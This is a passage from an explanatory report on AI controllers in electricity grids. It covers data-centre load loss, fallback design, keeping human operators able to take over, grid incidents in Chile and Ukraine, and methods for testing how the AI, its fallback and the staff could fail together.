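1. collect each site's electrical data and protection settings, including when it leaves the grid and when it returns;
2. study at least once a year how stable the grid is in areas with such sites;
3. repeat the relevant studies when a site grows, changes its settings or changes its use;
4. test new sites before they enter service, if possible with a voltage change of at least 10 percent while the computers are running;
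5. correct weaknesses on the grid so that routine faults don't cut off firm customers;
6. install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a fault;
7. set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites.

Ignoring these actions carries no penalty, according to *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026). The draft's fifth action also excludes cases in which customers disconnect their own demand, as happened in Virginia. It asks grid companies to work with data centres on staying connected, but only "where possible". The second action covers such losses in studies, so the alert does more to help predict these events than to prevent them.

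The most direct way to address the cause is ride-through, which means staying connected, or returning almost immediately, during a brief disturbance that the grid clears by itself. The most dips that fell within any one minute in July 2024 was four, so a counting rule that required five dips instead of three would not have triggered. The utility could also have left more time between its attempts to reconnect, but outages from temporary faults would then have lasted longer.

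Data centres have reasons to be cautious about riding through disturbances. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that riding through lets a disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites need only new settings, but others need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment can't ride through. He still argues for ending the counting rules and matching the settings to utilities' practice. PJM asked federal regulators for its own ride-through rules in November 2026, citing the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

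Staggered switching helps when sites have to leave the grid. Savalia says so many sites trip together because their designs are copied from campus to campus. If fifteen sites of 100 MW each left at ten-second intervals, the grid would lose 100 MW of load at a time over 140 seconds instead of 1,500 MW at once. Generators could follow these smaller steps much more easily. The last sites would need enough battery time to wait, so the order should depend on each site's battery time.

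A gradual return matters just as much, because 1,500 MW of demand reconnecting at once would cause a sudden shortage. At 50 MW a minute, the return would take half an hour. NERC recommends writing such rates into the agreements between utilities and large customers. The operator should also be able to pause the return if the grid is still weak.

The same remedies apply to AI controllers. Suppose one supplier's cloud service controls 100 batteries, each delivering 10 MW, and the service fails. If the fallback drops every battery to zero, it removes 1,000 MW from the grid at once. If each battery instead reduces its output steadily from its current level over ten minutes, the grid loses 100 MW a minute. The switching point must allow for the energy used in any extra time. A 60 MW battery that waits five minutes before reducing its output uses another 5 MWh, so its monitor would have to act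 at 17 MWh instead of 12.

### Is it wrong to remove a better controller in a crisis?

Switching off the AI during a storm could lengthen outages if it outperforms the fallback. This objection is serious because better decisions matter most in a crisis, and a fallback that nobody has used for a year may perform badly too.

Whether to leave the AI on during a crisis depends on how often it fails badly. Suppose repairs after a storm take 10 hours with a working AI, 12 hours with the fallback, and 40 hours if the AI fails and nobody notices in time. Leaving the AI on makes repairs faster, on average, if it fails in fewer than one storm in 15. A monitor that catches half of those failures early enough to limit repairs to 12 hours raises that threshold to one storm in eight. If the monitor also switches off a working AI in a quarter of storms, the threshold falls to about one in ten. A good monitor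 therefore strengthens the case for using AI in a crisis, but false alarms reduce the benefit.

A utility that has one major storm a year would need decades to learn whether its AI fails in one storm in 15 or one in 8. Suppliers can demonstrate performance mostly on ordinary days, and the models that do best on those days can do worse than others in extreme conditions, as AI weather models did in record heat and cold. But PJM's forecasts stayed accurate in the cold of January 2024, so bad weather alone is a poor reason to remove a model.

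It makes more sense to trigger the fallback on evidence that the AI is unreliable than on the declaration of an emergency. Missing data, an exceeded limit or a run of growing errors all justify a switch. Without such evidence, the right default depends on how fast a mistake does harm and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong crew assignment wastes an hour and a dispatcher can reverse it, so the tool can keep making suggestions. A wrong command to a substation can start a cascade in seconds. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

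Operators can also reduce the AI's authority without removing it. In a storm, the battery's simple controller could set the basic output and let the AI adjust it by up to 10 MW in either direction. The grid would still benefit somewhat from the AI's better judgement, and would lose at most 10 MW to a bad decision instead of 60.

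## Keeping people able to take over

An automatic fallback usually only gives people time to take over. When a crew-dispatch tool fails, for example, crews can finish their current jobs, but dispatchers then have to assign the next ones themselves. Emergency plans often cover this handover with a single line, such as "operators will revert to manual control". Whether operators can do so depends on how recently they have practised and how much they know about the system's current state.

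### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes the operator's job harder while removing the practice it requires. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, including the routine work that would have kept operators in practice, and leave operators the hardest cases, such as rare faults.

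Manual skill fades first when operators stop using it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has only watched the automation for years may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual work, which the next generation would lack. A dispatcher hired after the dispatch tool was introduced has the same gap in experience.

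Operators also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

Asking people to watch the automation closely doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must notice if the alarms fail, and FirstEnergy's operators did not in 2003. Making staff log the readings helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

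In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an argument based on earlier studies, Bainbridge wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Automation at the time mostly followed rules that an operator could learn, and machine-learning models are harder to check.

### Experiments on takeover and automation bias

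Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured some of these effects in 204 students directing simulated air traffic. For half of the students, the software detected aircraft that would pass too close together and changed one aircraft's altitude. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took longer to resolve the missed conflicts. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose, as they would in a disaster.

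This fits an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that more automation improves routine performance but weakens people's awareness of the situation and their ability to take over, although some studies have found exceptions. The students' software failed on one conflict in five. A real tool may work for months without an obvious failure, which would leave its users less prepared for one, but they would also be more experienced than the students.

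Takeover is harder still if nobody realises that the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how AI predictions affect nurses' judgement. They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each rate how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases, according to their own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

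Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100 percent means that, on average, participants worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were. CISA suggests that operators ask for explanations of AI output, but in this study, highlighting the relevant data beside the prediction made no significant difference.

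Other studies suggest that automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias at the US Military Academy than among the general public. Training may explain the difference, but people who enter a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

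*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If dispatchers can accept a crew assignment with one click but need six to change it, they are more likely to accept errors. Making both equally easy is a simple improvement.

Evidence from control rooms is thinner. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants tended to see an AI adviser as additional work. Bainbridge had cited a similar 1980 result in which operators with computer help did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. She also cited a study in which people overrode the computer more often when they were busy. Staff under pressure may therefore either accept everything the tool suggests or ignore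 it.

Simpler help, such as software that filters out less important alarms, can work. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter with participants, mostly engineering students, who handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The filter made little difference in the two simpler faults. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, fewer participants with the filter let the reactor overheat, but their adjustments were less accurate.

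*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based advisers in a working grid control room. It offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and leaves the choice to them. Comparing plans may keep operators thinking about the grid, but such tools are so new that operators have little experience of losing one in an emergency.

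### Chile, 2025: restoring a grid without SCADA

On 25 February 2025 Chile's national grid collapsed too quickly for anyone to take over, so its staff were tested during the recovery. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation from the national grid coordinator, traces the collapse to work on the communications module of a protection system, which disconnects a line if the current differs between its two ends. When staff resynchronised the module, they unintentionally caused the system to disconnect both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line carrying about 1,800 MW from north to south.

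The grid split in two 1.6 seconds later. The centre and south, which made up about 70 percent of the system, collapsed in about four seconds, and the north in about four minutes. Velar, Espinoza and colleagues write in *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* that Chile could probably have avoided a total blackout if generators and emergency schemes had met existing requirements. These were conventional automatic systems, so the case is evidence about recovery rather than about AI.

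To restart a dead grid, operators begin with black-start generators, which need no outside power. Each one energises nearby lines, supplies some customers and provides power for other plants to start. Operators then match the frequency and voltage of the separate areas and join them. In Chile, several black-start facilities failed to synchronise with the grid. Several regional restoration centres also lost SCADA, so their staff could not see or control the equipment they were supposed to restart. One of the largest transmission companies had no SCADA for three hours.

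Even so, 90 percent of regulated demand, mostly homes and small businesses, was back within nine hours, and all demand within 24. Velar says the failures delayed recovery but doesn't estimate by how much. The coordinator has since begun auditing transmission companies' SCADA and communications, and plans more operator training and more tests of the recovery plan.

### Ukraine, 2015: switching by hand

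On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The crews had an easier task than Chile's operators because the national grid was still running and they only had to reconnect local networks to it.

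A more automated utility may no longer be able to send enough crews to operate its substations by hand. Once operators can switch equipment from a control room, there is less reason to keep crews near every substation. If 60 substations each need a visit, with 30 minutes of travel and 20 minutes of work, a single crew would take 50 hours to reach and switch them all.

| Crews available | Clear roads | Travel time doubled by a storm |
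|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 26 hours 40 minutes |

If the batteries that power relays and breaker controls last eight hours, three crews in the storm would reach only 18 substations in time. The number of trained crews therefore matters as much as whether the equipment can be operated by hand. Crews also need keys, and a way to block remote commands at the site so that a faulty controller can't undo their work. If an AI often rearranges the network, crews may find lines connected in a way they have never seen. Before a storm, operators could return the grid to a familiar arrangement, unless this would overload a line.

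### What to prepare

Staffing should match demand in the worst hour, and Waymo's remote support in San Francisco fell short of this. The imaginary dispatch tool produces 600 assignments an hour for four dispatchers. If assigning a job by hand takes four minutes, a dispatcher can do 15 an hour, and the utility would need 40 dispatchers. It probably can't find that many, so it has to simplify the work. A dispatcher could give each foreman ten neighbouring faults at a time and let the foreman choose the order. If each batch takes ten minutes, ten dispatchers are just enough. Two 12-hour shifts need 20 people, and if the storm keeps a quarter of staff at home, the call-out list needs at least 27 names.

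Dispatchers also need a record of the network that they can read without the tool or its servers. It should show which breakers are open, which lines have crews working on them, which customers are critical and whom to call at each site. The crew locations are the most urgent part, because switching on a line that someone is repairing could kill them. Staff can print a new copy at the start of each shift and whenever a storm warning arrives, with the time on every page. An offline laptop is easier to search than paper, but its battery will run down.

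Radios and satellite phones must keep working for longer than the outage lasts. Given Chile's experience, 24 hours of backup power is a more sensible minimum than the four hours that the radio masts' batteries last in the dispatch example. Tests should cut mains power at the masts as well as in the control room.

Practice has to be regular. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A dispatch centre with 20 dispatchers, four on duty at a time, could turn off the tool's recommendations for two hours a week. If dispatchers took turns, each would practise about ten times a year. The tool could keep running in the background so that supervisors could later compare its choices with the dispatchers'. Repairs may be a little slower during those two hours, which is acceptable on a quiet day.

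Working on quiet days doesn't prepare staff for storms, but a simulator can replay an old storm or introduce a fault that only the trainer knows about. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, since nobody can rehearse every fault. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a voltage reading. Formal exercises with other organisations can build on this training.

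People should practise only the jobs they could actually do. Nobody can set a battery's output every second, so its operators should practise adjusting the simple controller that takes over from the AI. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

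The supervisor on duty needs the authority to switch off the AI without calling a manager or the supplier. CISA advises buyers to specify when they can disable AI features and to keep that control themselves. The switch must also work when the supplier's cloud is unreachable. Supervisors will hesitate to use it if they expect to be blamed when the AI turns out to have been right, so managers should say in advance that reasonable mistakes of this kind are acceptable.

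### Changing over to manual control

For the dispatch tool, the sequence could run as follows.

1. **Declare the change.** Any dispatcher can report a problem, but the shift supervisor declares manual dispatch and writes down the time. If the supervisor doesn't answer within two minutes, a named deputy decides.
2. **Stop new commands.** The supervisor blocks further assignments from the tool. Crews continue with the jobs they have, unless a job is dangerous.
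3. **Tell those who act on the output.** Crews hear first, by radio, then the grid control room and emergency services. The supplier can wait.
4. **Find out what is true now.** Each crew reports where it is, what it is doing and whether it is working on a line. Dispatchers correct the latest printout.
5. **Deal with danger, then simplify.** Live wires on the ground and hospitals come first. The supervisor then divides the remaining faults by district.
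6. **Separate repair from operation.** One person works with the supplier on the tool, while everyone else runs the service and records each decision with its time.

An AI may have been running a power grid with margins too thin for people to manage at their slower pace, so when operators take over, they should first stabilise the system, for example by starting more reserve plants and reducing the load on lines near their limits. The automatic fallback must also last long enough for operators to understand the situation. If a battery reduces its output to zero over ten minutes and operators need 30, another power source has to fill the 20-minute gap.

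### Returning control to the AI

Staff may want the tool back as soon as it restarts, especially if they are exhausted. But its records will be out of date, because they won't include work done by hand. It could send a crew to a line that another crew has already repaired or, if it controls switches, energise a line that is still under repair. Before the tool is used again, someone has to enter the manual log and check it with the crews.

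The supervisor should also know why the tool failed, or at least have evidence that the cause is gone. If it failed because the meter network was down, the readings must be arriving again with current time stamps. Conditions must be back within the tool's operating envelope, the stated range in which it is allowed to act. The 2003 blackout showed that a successful restart is not enough.

The tool should then make recommendations that nobody acts on, while dispatchers compare them with their own decisions. Twenty good recommendations in a row are weak evidence, because a tool that gets one in 20 wrong has about a 36 percent chance of producing them. Its chance of producing 60 in a row is only about 5 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the test should include several districts and kinds of fault.

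If the tool passes, the supervisor can return one district to it and wait an hour before adding others. Crews need to hear about each change, or they may receive orders from both the tool and a dispatcher. A shift change is a poor time to return a district because the people who know what happened are leaving. Before returning the first district, the supervisor should set a condition for going back to manual control, such as two wrong assignments in an hour.

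### Signs that the fallback exists only on paper

A visitor can check much of this in an afternoon by asking for records and watching staff try the first steps.

| What the plan promises | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff will take over" | Names and dates from the last three manual sessions | The only people who have done it are retired or work days |
| Enough people for a surge | The calculation for the busiest hour | It uses average workload, or counts the same people for two jobs |
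| Printed maps and lists | The copy in the control room | It is months old, or the current one is on the server |
| Independent radio | A call with mains power off at both ends | Nobody has tried it for longer than an hour |
| Authority to switch off the AI | The last time a supervisor used it | The supervisor would first call a manager |
| Black-start generators | A record of one starting and joining a live grid | The test only started the engine |
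| A return procedure | The log from the last return | Staff restarted the tool and carried on |

An organisation whose records show only successful drills may be choosing easy ones. One drill in which the radio failed and someone fixed it is better evidence of a working fallback than ten that went smoothly on a weekday morning. The best person to ask about the fallback is whoever is on duty on a Sunday night. If that person can't find the printed map or doesn't know how to stop the tool, the plan will probably fail in a storm.

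## Estimating and testing for joint failure

To judge whether preparations such as printed maps and trained dispatchers are good enough, a utility needs to estimate how often the AI, its fallback and the staff would all fail in the same emergency. The average failure rates that suppliers usually quote for each part are a poor guide to this.

### Failure rates on crisis days

Suppose a region has a crisis on 1 percent of days, or three to four days a year. Its AI controller fails on 0.1 percent of normal days and 10 percent of crisis days. Its average failure rate over all days is

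0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199

or about 0.2 percent. Someone who assumes that crises and AI failures are independent will multiply this average by 1 percent and expect both on 0.002 percent of days, or once in about 138 years. But the controller fails on one crisis day in ten, so both happen on 0.1 percent of days. That is once every 2.7 years, about 50 times as often.

The calculation requires the conditional failure rate, the chance that the AI fails given a crisis. This is hard to measure because crisis days are rare. Even with a 10 percent rate, the controller has about a two-in-three chance of getting through its first year without failing on a crisis day. Operators can learn faster by pooling records with other users of the same product. They can also count lesser faults, which are more common, such as late outputs or forecasts that miss by more than 10 percent.

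The fallback also has a conditional failure rate. Suppose it fails in 5 percent of tests on calm days, but in 30 percent of the crises in which the AI has already failed, because roads are blocked and telephones are down. The region would then expect to lose both the AI and the fallback in a crisis once in nine years, rather than once in 55 years as calculated from the calm-day rate.

### Shared causes and the beta-factor

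Reliability engineers use the beta-factor, β, to allow for common-cause failures. They call a system and its backup "channels", and β is the share of each channel's failures whose cause also disables the other. If each channel fails with probability p when needed, both fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table is for two channels that each fail once in 100 demands. A demand is an occasion when the channel has to work.

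| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 10,000 demands |
| 2 percent | 3,400 demands |
| 5 percent | 1,700 demands |
| 10 percent | 930 demands |
| 20 percent | 480 demands |

Adding a third channel that shares the same causes of failure barely helps. With β at 10 percent, all three would fail together about once in 1,000 demands, compared with once in 930 for two. Halving β, for example with a separate power supply or data source, would reduce joint failures far more.

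Engineers can estimate β from failure records. If a log contains 20 failures of the main channel, and the backup failed from the same cause in two of them, the estimate is 10 percent. With so few failures, however, the true value could plausibly be between 1 and 32 percent, which would put the joint failure rate between about once in 5,000 demands and once in 300. An estimate based on ordinary days may also be too low for a storm, which adds shared causes of failure such as flooding and power cuts.

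### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Buying a second model from another supplier may lower β less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from large language models, because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

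Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer of two AI products should therefore ask both suppliers which underlying model they use.

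Voting among models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often went against it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one, they all chose the same wrong answer. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

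These percentages show how often models agree once both are wrong, whereas β depends on how often they are wrong together, so the percentages can't be used as values of β. A legal quiz is also very different from a demand forecast. During Winter Storm Elliott, several grid operators underestimated demand at the same time, which is closer evidence.

A utility can check in an afternoon whether its demand forecasts tend to fail together. Suppose each of two models misses demand by more than 5 percent in 100 of the year's 8,760 hours. If their errors were independent, they would both miss in only about one hour that year. If they both miss in 40, the second model is a poor backup for the first, and the utility should check whether those hours fall on its worst days.

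Using one AI to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. A language model that reviews another's switching plan could miss an error for the same reason. A power-flow calculation is a better check because it uses physical equations.

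### Using incident records

NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises faults on the North American grid. Its entries from April 2022 to March 2024 show how backups and checks fail in practice, and an operator can turn many of the entries into tests for an AI controller. They concern conventional equipment and software, so they can't show how often learned models fail.

PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) adds three cases in which problems with the links between control centres interrupted monitoring of the grid. In one, two servers both acted as the main server, their databases diverged, and the energy management system needed a cold start. In another, the servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data. The table combines examples from both documents.

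| What happened | A matching test for an AI controller |
|---|---|
| Software that estimates the state of the grid kept producing results from readings that had stopped updating | Freeze a data feed without marking it as old |
| An antivirus fault froze live control servers, but had not appeared on test servers with a lighter load | Run tests with as much data as a storm would produce |
| After a routine model update, automatic generation control sent invalid set-points to power plants | Compare the controller's commands before and after each update |
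| A link between control centres carried data in only one direction | Block one direction and leave the other open |
| A fibre link failed while its microwave alternative was out for planned work, and several substations lost contact for 11.5 hours | Repeat the disconnection test during maintenance |

Incident records are much less useful for estimating rates. NERC's guide describes how several companies with the same supplier lost their energy management systems while loading a new database. It doesn't give the number of that supplier's customers who loaded a new database without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. NERC and the companies also choose instructive cases, which may not be typical.

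The way incidents are labelled can also hide cases. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* criticises NERC for not doing so. NERC's guide puts many software faults under "Communications", and a fault in a learned model could easily be recorded there too. The titles of the two lessons in NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), on a SCADA failover and a loss of telecommunications, don't show whether AI was involved.

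Public registries of AI incidents have a different bias, because they depend heavily on news reports. The Machine Record has entries on Waymo's stranded cars, the latest from November 2026, but anyone in the street could see them. A poor demand forecast may never be known outside the control room unless a regulator investigates. A lack of grid cases in a registry is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

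### Replays and simulated disasters

In a replay, testers feed the AI recorded data from a past disaster and compare its output with what happened. Replays are inexpensive and can reveal large forecasting errors or a tool that treats missing readings as zero. The data must arrive with the same gaps and delays as in the original disaster. Many archives contain later corrections, and a replay of corrected data would not show how the AI handles readings that stop updating.

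Replaying records of past disasters works better for testing forecasts than for testing controllers, because once a controller opens a line that the operators kept closed, the recorded readings no longer describe the grid. Testers then need a simulator to work out what would have happened next. Past disasters also happened on grids that differ from today's. Testers can't use the records from 2003, for example, to find out how a controller would respond if data centres dropped 3,800 MW of demand within minutes.

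Simulations can combine events that have never happened together. For the storm-crew dispatch tool, testers could combine four kinds of weather, four states of the meter data (complete, a tenth missing, half missing and frozen) and three states of the cloud service (working, slow and down). This gives 48 combinations, or 480 runs if testers start each combination at ten different times of day.

The most informative runs are those in which failures cause more harm together than the sum of what each causes alone. Suppose during extreme wind, lost meter data lengthens the average repair by one hour and a cloud outage lengthens it by two. If both together add nine hours, the fallback for one probably needs the other to be working. Perhaps dispatchers without meter data look up customers' calls in the cloud. The order of events also matters, because a cloud outage that begins before the wind arrives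 leaves time to print maps.

Tests should include gradual faults. In Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), the consultant Matt Morris gives the example of a pressure valve whose readings slowly drift, which an AI might accept as normal variation. Another consultant, Sanchit Vir Gogia, recommends that companies describe the worst-case behaviour of every AI component, including what it would do if it misread demand. These descriptions would give testers a list of scenarios.

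A simulation can still miss problems its designers left out. The L2RPN controllers, for instance, always had an accurate map of the grid. Testers can reduce this risk by asking field crews and dispatchers what went wrong in the last storm and adding those problems to the simulator.

### Tests on the live system

Testers can also run the AI beside the operators without letting it act, which is often called shadow mode. This puts customers at little risk, and because it uses real data, it can reveal late outputs, false alarms and disagreements with experienced staff. But when the AI and the operators disagree, only the operators' decision takes effect, so testers don't learn how the AI's decision would have turned out. Shadow mode also can't show whether staff will come to depend on the AI once it is in charge.

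A trial may also finish before anything difficult happens. If a region has two major storms a year on average, arriving at random, a six-month trial has a 37 percent chance of including none. The operator could extend the trial until it has covered a set number of storms, but this might take years.

To find out whether the fallback works, someone has to disconnect the AI on purpose. The test can reveal dependencies that the inventory missed and show how long staff take to notice the loss. It also carries some risk, as in Chile, where the blackout began with work on a protection system's communications. Testers should start on a quiet day, with extra staff on duty and an agreed stopping point.

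Switching the tool off cleanly is the easiest version of this test, because staff can see a blank screen. Later tests should slow the tool down, freeze its output or block messages in one direction. They should also last long enough for batteries to run down. Running them at night with a reduced team would make them more like a storm.

PJM also lists the practice of stationing operations staff at the backup control centre during routine work, which should reveal many faults there without a special test.

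### Exercises with other organisations

A utility can't find out on its own whether its fallback conflicts with its neighbours' plans. NERC's information-sharing centre brings many utilities together every two years for a security exercise called GridEx. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023 (Graham 2025, *GridEx VIII*). The scenario combined a heat wave, an international sporting event and attacks on the grid with drones and other weapons (Developments Today, *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*).

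During the exercise, planners introduce "injects", prepared events to which participants respond. This can reveal problems that a software test would miss, such as missing contacts, conflicting plans and gaps in authority. For example, Utility Dive reports that after GridEx VIII, grid owners called for clearer federal guidance on drones because they fear penalties for bringing one down over their own equipment.

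An exercise message announcing that the forecasting tool has failed would skip the hardest part, which is noticing the failure. A control centre could instead put a forecast that is 12 percent too low into its training simulator without telling the operators. Some control centres already have the means to do this. According to Gate 15 (2026), the current manager of GridEx developed realistic simulator scenarios for earlier rounds of the exercise while at the utility Eversource.

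Liberty Eclipse, an annual exercise that the US Department of Energy sponsors on Plum Island, New York, is more hands-on. Utility staff face real attack techniques in an environment that closely resembles their own systems (Homeland Security News Wire, *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*). Both exercises focus on attacks, so organisers would have to add a scenario in which an AI fails by accident. Small utilities could try this with "GridEx-in-a-Box", a shorter version of GridEx that lets them choose which injects to use.

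### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI gets through 300 simulated storms without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. After n independent trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty trials without a failure give a limit of about 10 percent, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000.

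The trials must be independent. If 300 hours of clean operation come from three long storms, the hours within each storm are similar. In the worst case they amount to only three trials, and the AI could still fail in as many as 63 percent of storms. Developers who correct the AI after a failure also need to test it on new scenarios, because passing the old ones may only show that they fixed those cases.

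The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. The AI controller that fails on one crisis day in ten would have a 55 percent chance of running for 300 randomly chosen days without failing, because only about three of them would be crisis days. Three hundred simulated storms would test crisis performance much better, but the 1 percent limit would then apply only to storms as the simulator represents them.

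Testers should record the smallest reserve or longest delay in each trial, because a count of failures doesn't show how close the other trials came to failing. For example, T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026 Arctic Cold* (2026) reports that the electricity and gas systems had no significant disruptions in that winter's storms. But NERC's chief executive said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge", and emergency government orders had made extra resources available.

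### Pass criteria for the whole system

A model can meet its accuracy target while the service fails, so the test criteria should measure what happens to the people who depend on the service. The table gives examples, with invented thresholds, for the dispatch tool on a simulated night with a storm, lost meter data and a cloud outage.

| Test of the software alone | Test of the whole service |
|---|---|
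| 95 percent of assignments are correct | A crew reaches every reported live wire within 60 minutes, whether the tool is working, wrong or off |
| The tool is available 99.9 percent of the time | Staff notice a lost or frozen tool within 5 minutes, and crews have new jobs within 20 |
| The backup server starts | Dispatchers can work by hand for 24 hours with mains power off at the radio masts |
| The tool restarts | No crew receives a finished job, and no line becomes live while someone is repairing it |

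The utility should agree on the thresholds with emergency services before the test, because once the result is known, it will be tempting to decide that 70 minutes was good enough.

The criteria should also limit the harm in any single storm. A tool that shortens repairs by one hour in nine storms and lengthens them by eight hours in the tenth is slightly better on average than the old method. Some utilities might accept that, but a hospital with six hours of generator fuel would not.

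Jones and colleagues recommend matching the rigour of testing to the consequences of failure. A replay and a review by engineers may be enough for predictive maintenance, while software that switches lines without human approval should also be tested through simulated joint failures, a period in shadow mode and deliberate disconnection.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Some public forecasts appear to offer a quick way to estimate the likelihood of a disaster. In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner (2026) suggests that a model could misclassify demand as instability and disconnect whole regions unnecessarily. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, says the cause might be a faulty update or "a misplaced decimal".

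That mechanism is plausible, since conventional generation control has sent invalid commands after a model update. But the press release gives no probability or method, and refers readers to a report for Gartner's clients. It also doesn't define a national shutdown. If a faulty AI update disrupted emergency call centres in several US states, as CrowdStrike's conventional update did in 2024, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

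CybersecAsia notes that Gartner's forecast comes without a method, and reports critics' view that such predictions overstate the role of AI and overlook weaknesses in how organisations run their systems. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, points to the automated accounts that AI systems use, which can spread one misconfiguration across many platforms. His company sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. The explanation is also compatible with Gartner's forecast, because an account with too many permissions could turn a small AI error into a large outage.

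Other consultants think Gartner is probably right. Bob Wilson of Info-Tech Research Group told Network World that the plausibility of a disaster from a bad AI decision was "quite strong". Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that foreign hackers already inside food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if they lost control of an AI agent. Neither gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

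GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* makes a more careful estimate, although it deals with deliberate attacks. It defines the event as $100 billion in damage and estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The report then examines how attackers could cause such a blackout and concludes that the main obstacle would be coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Readers can dispute each step, which they can't do with Gartner's press release.

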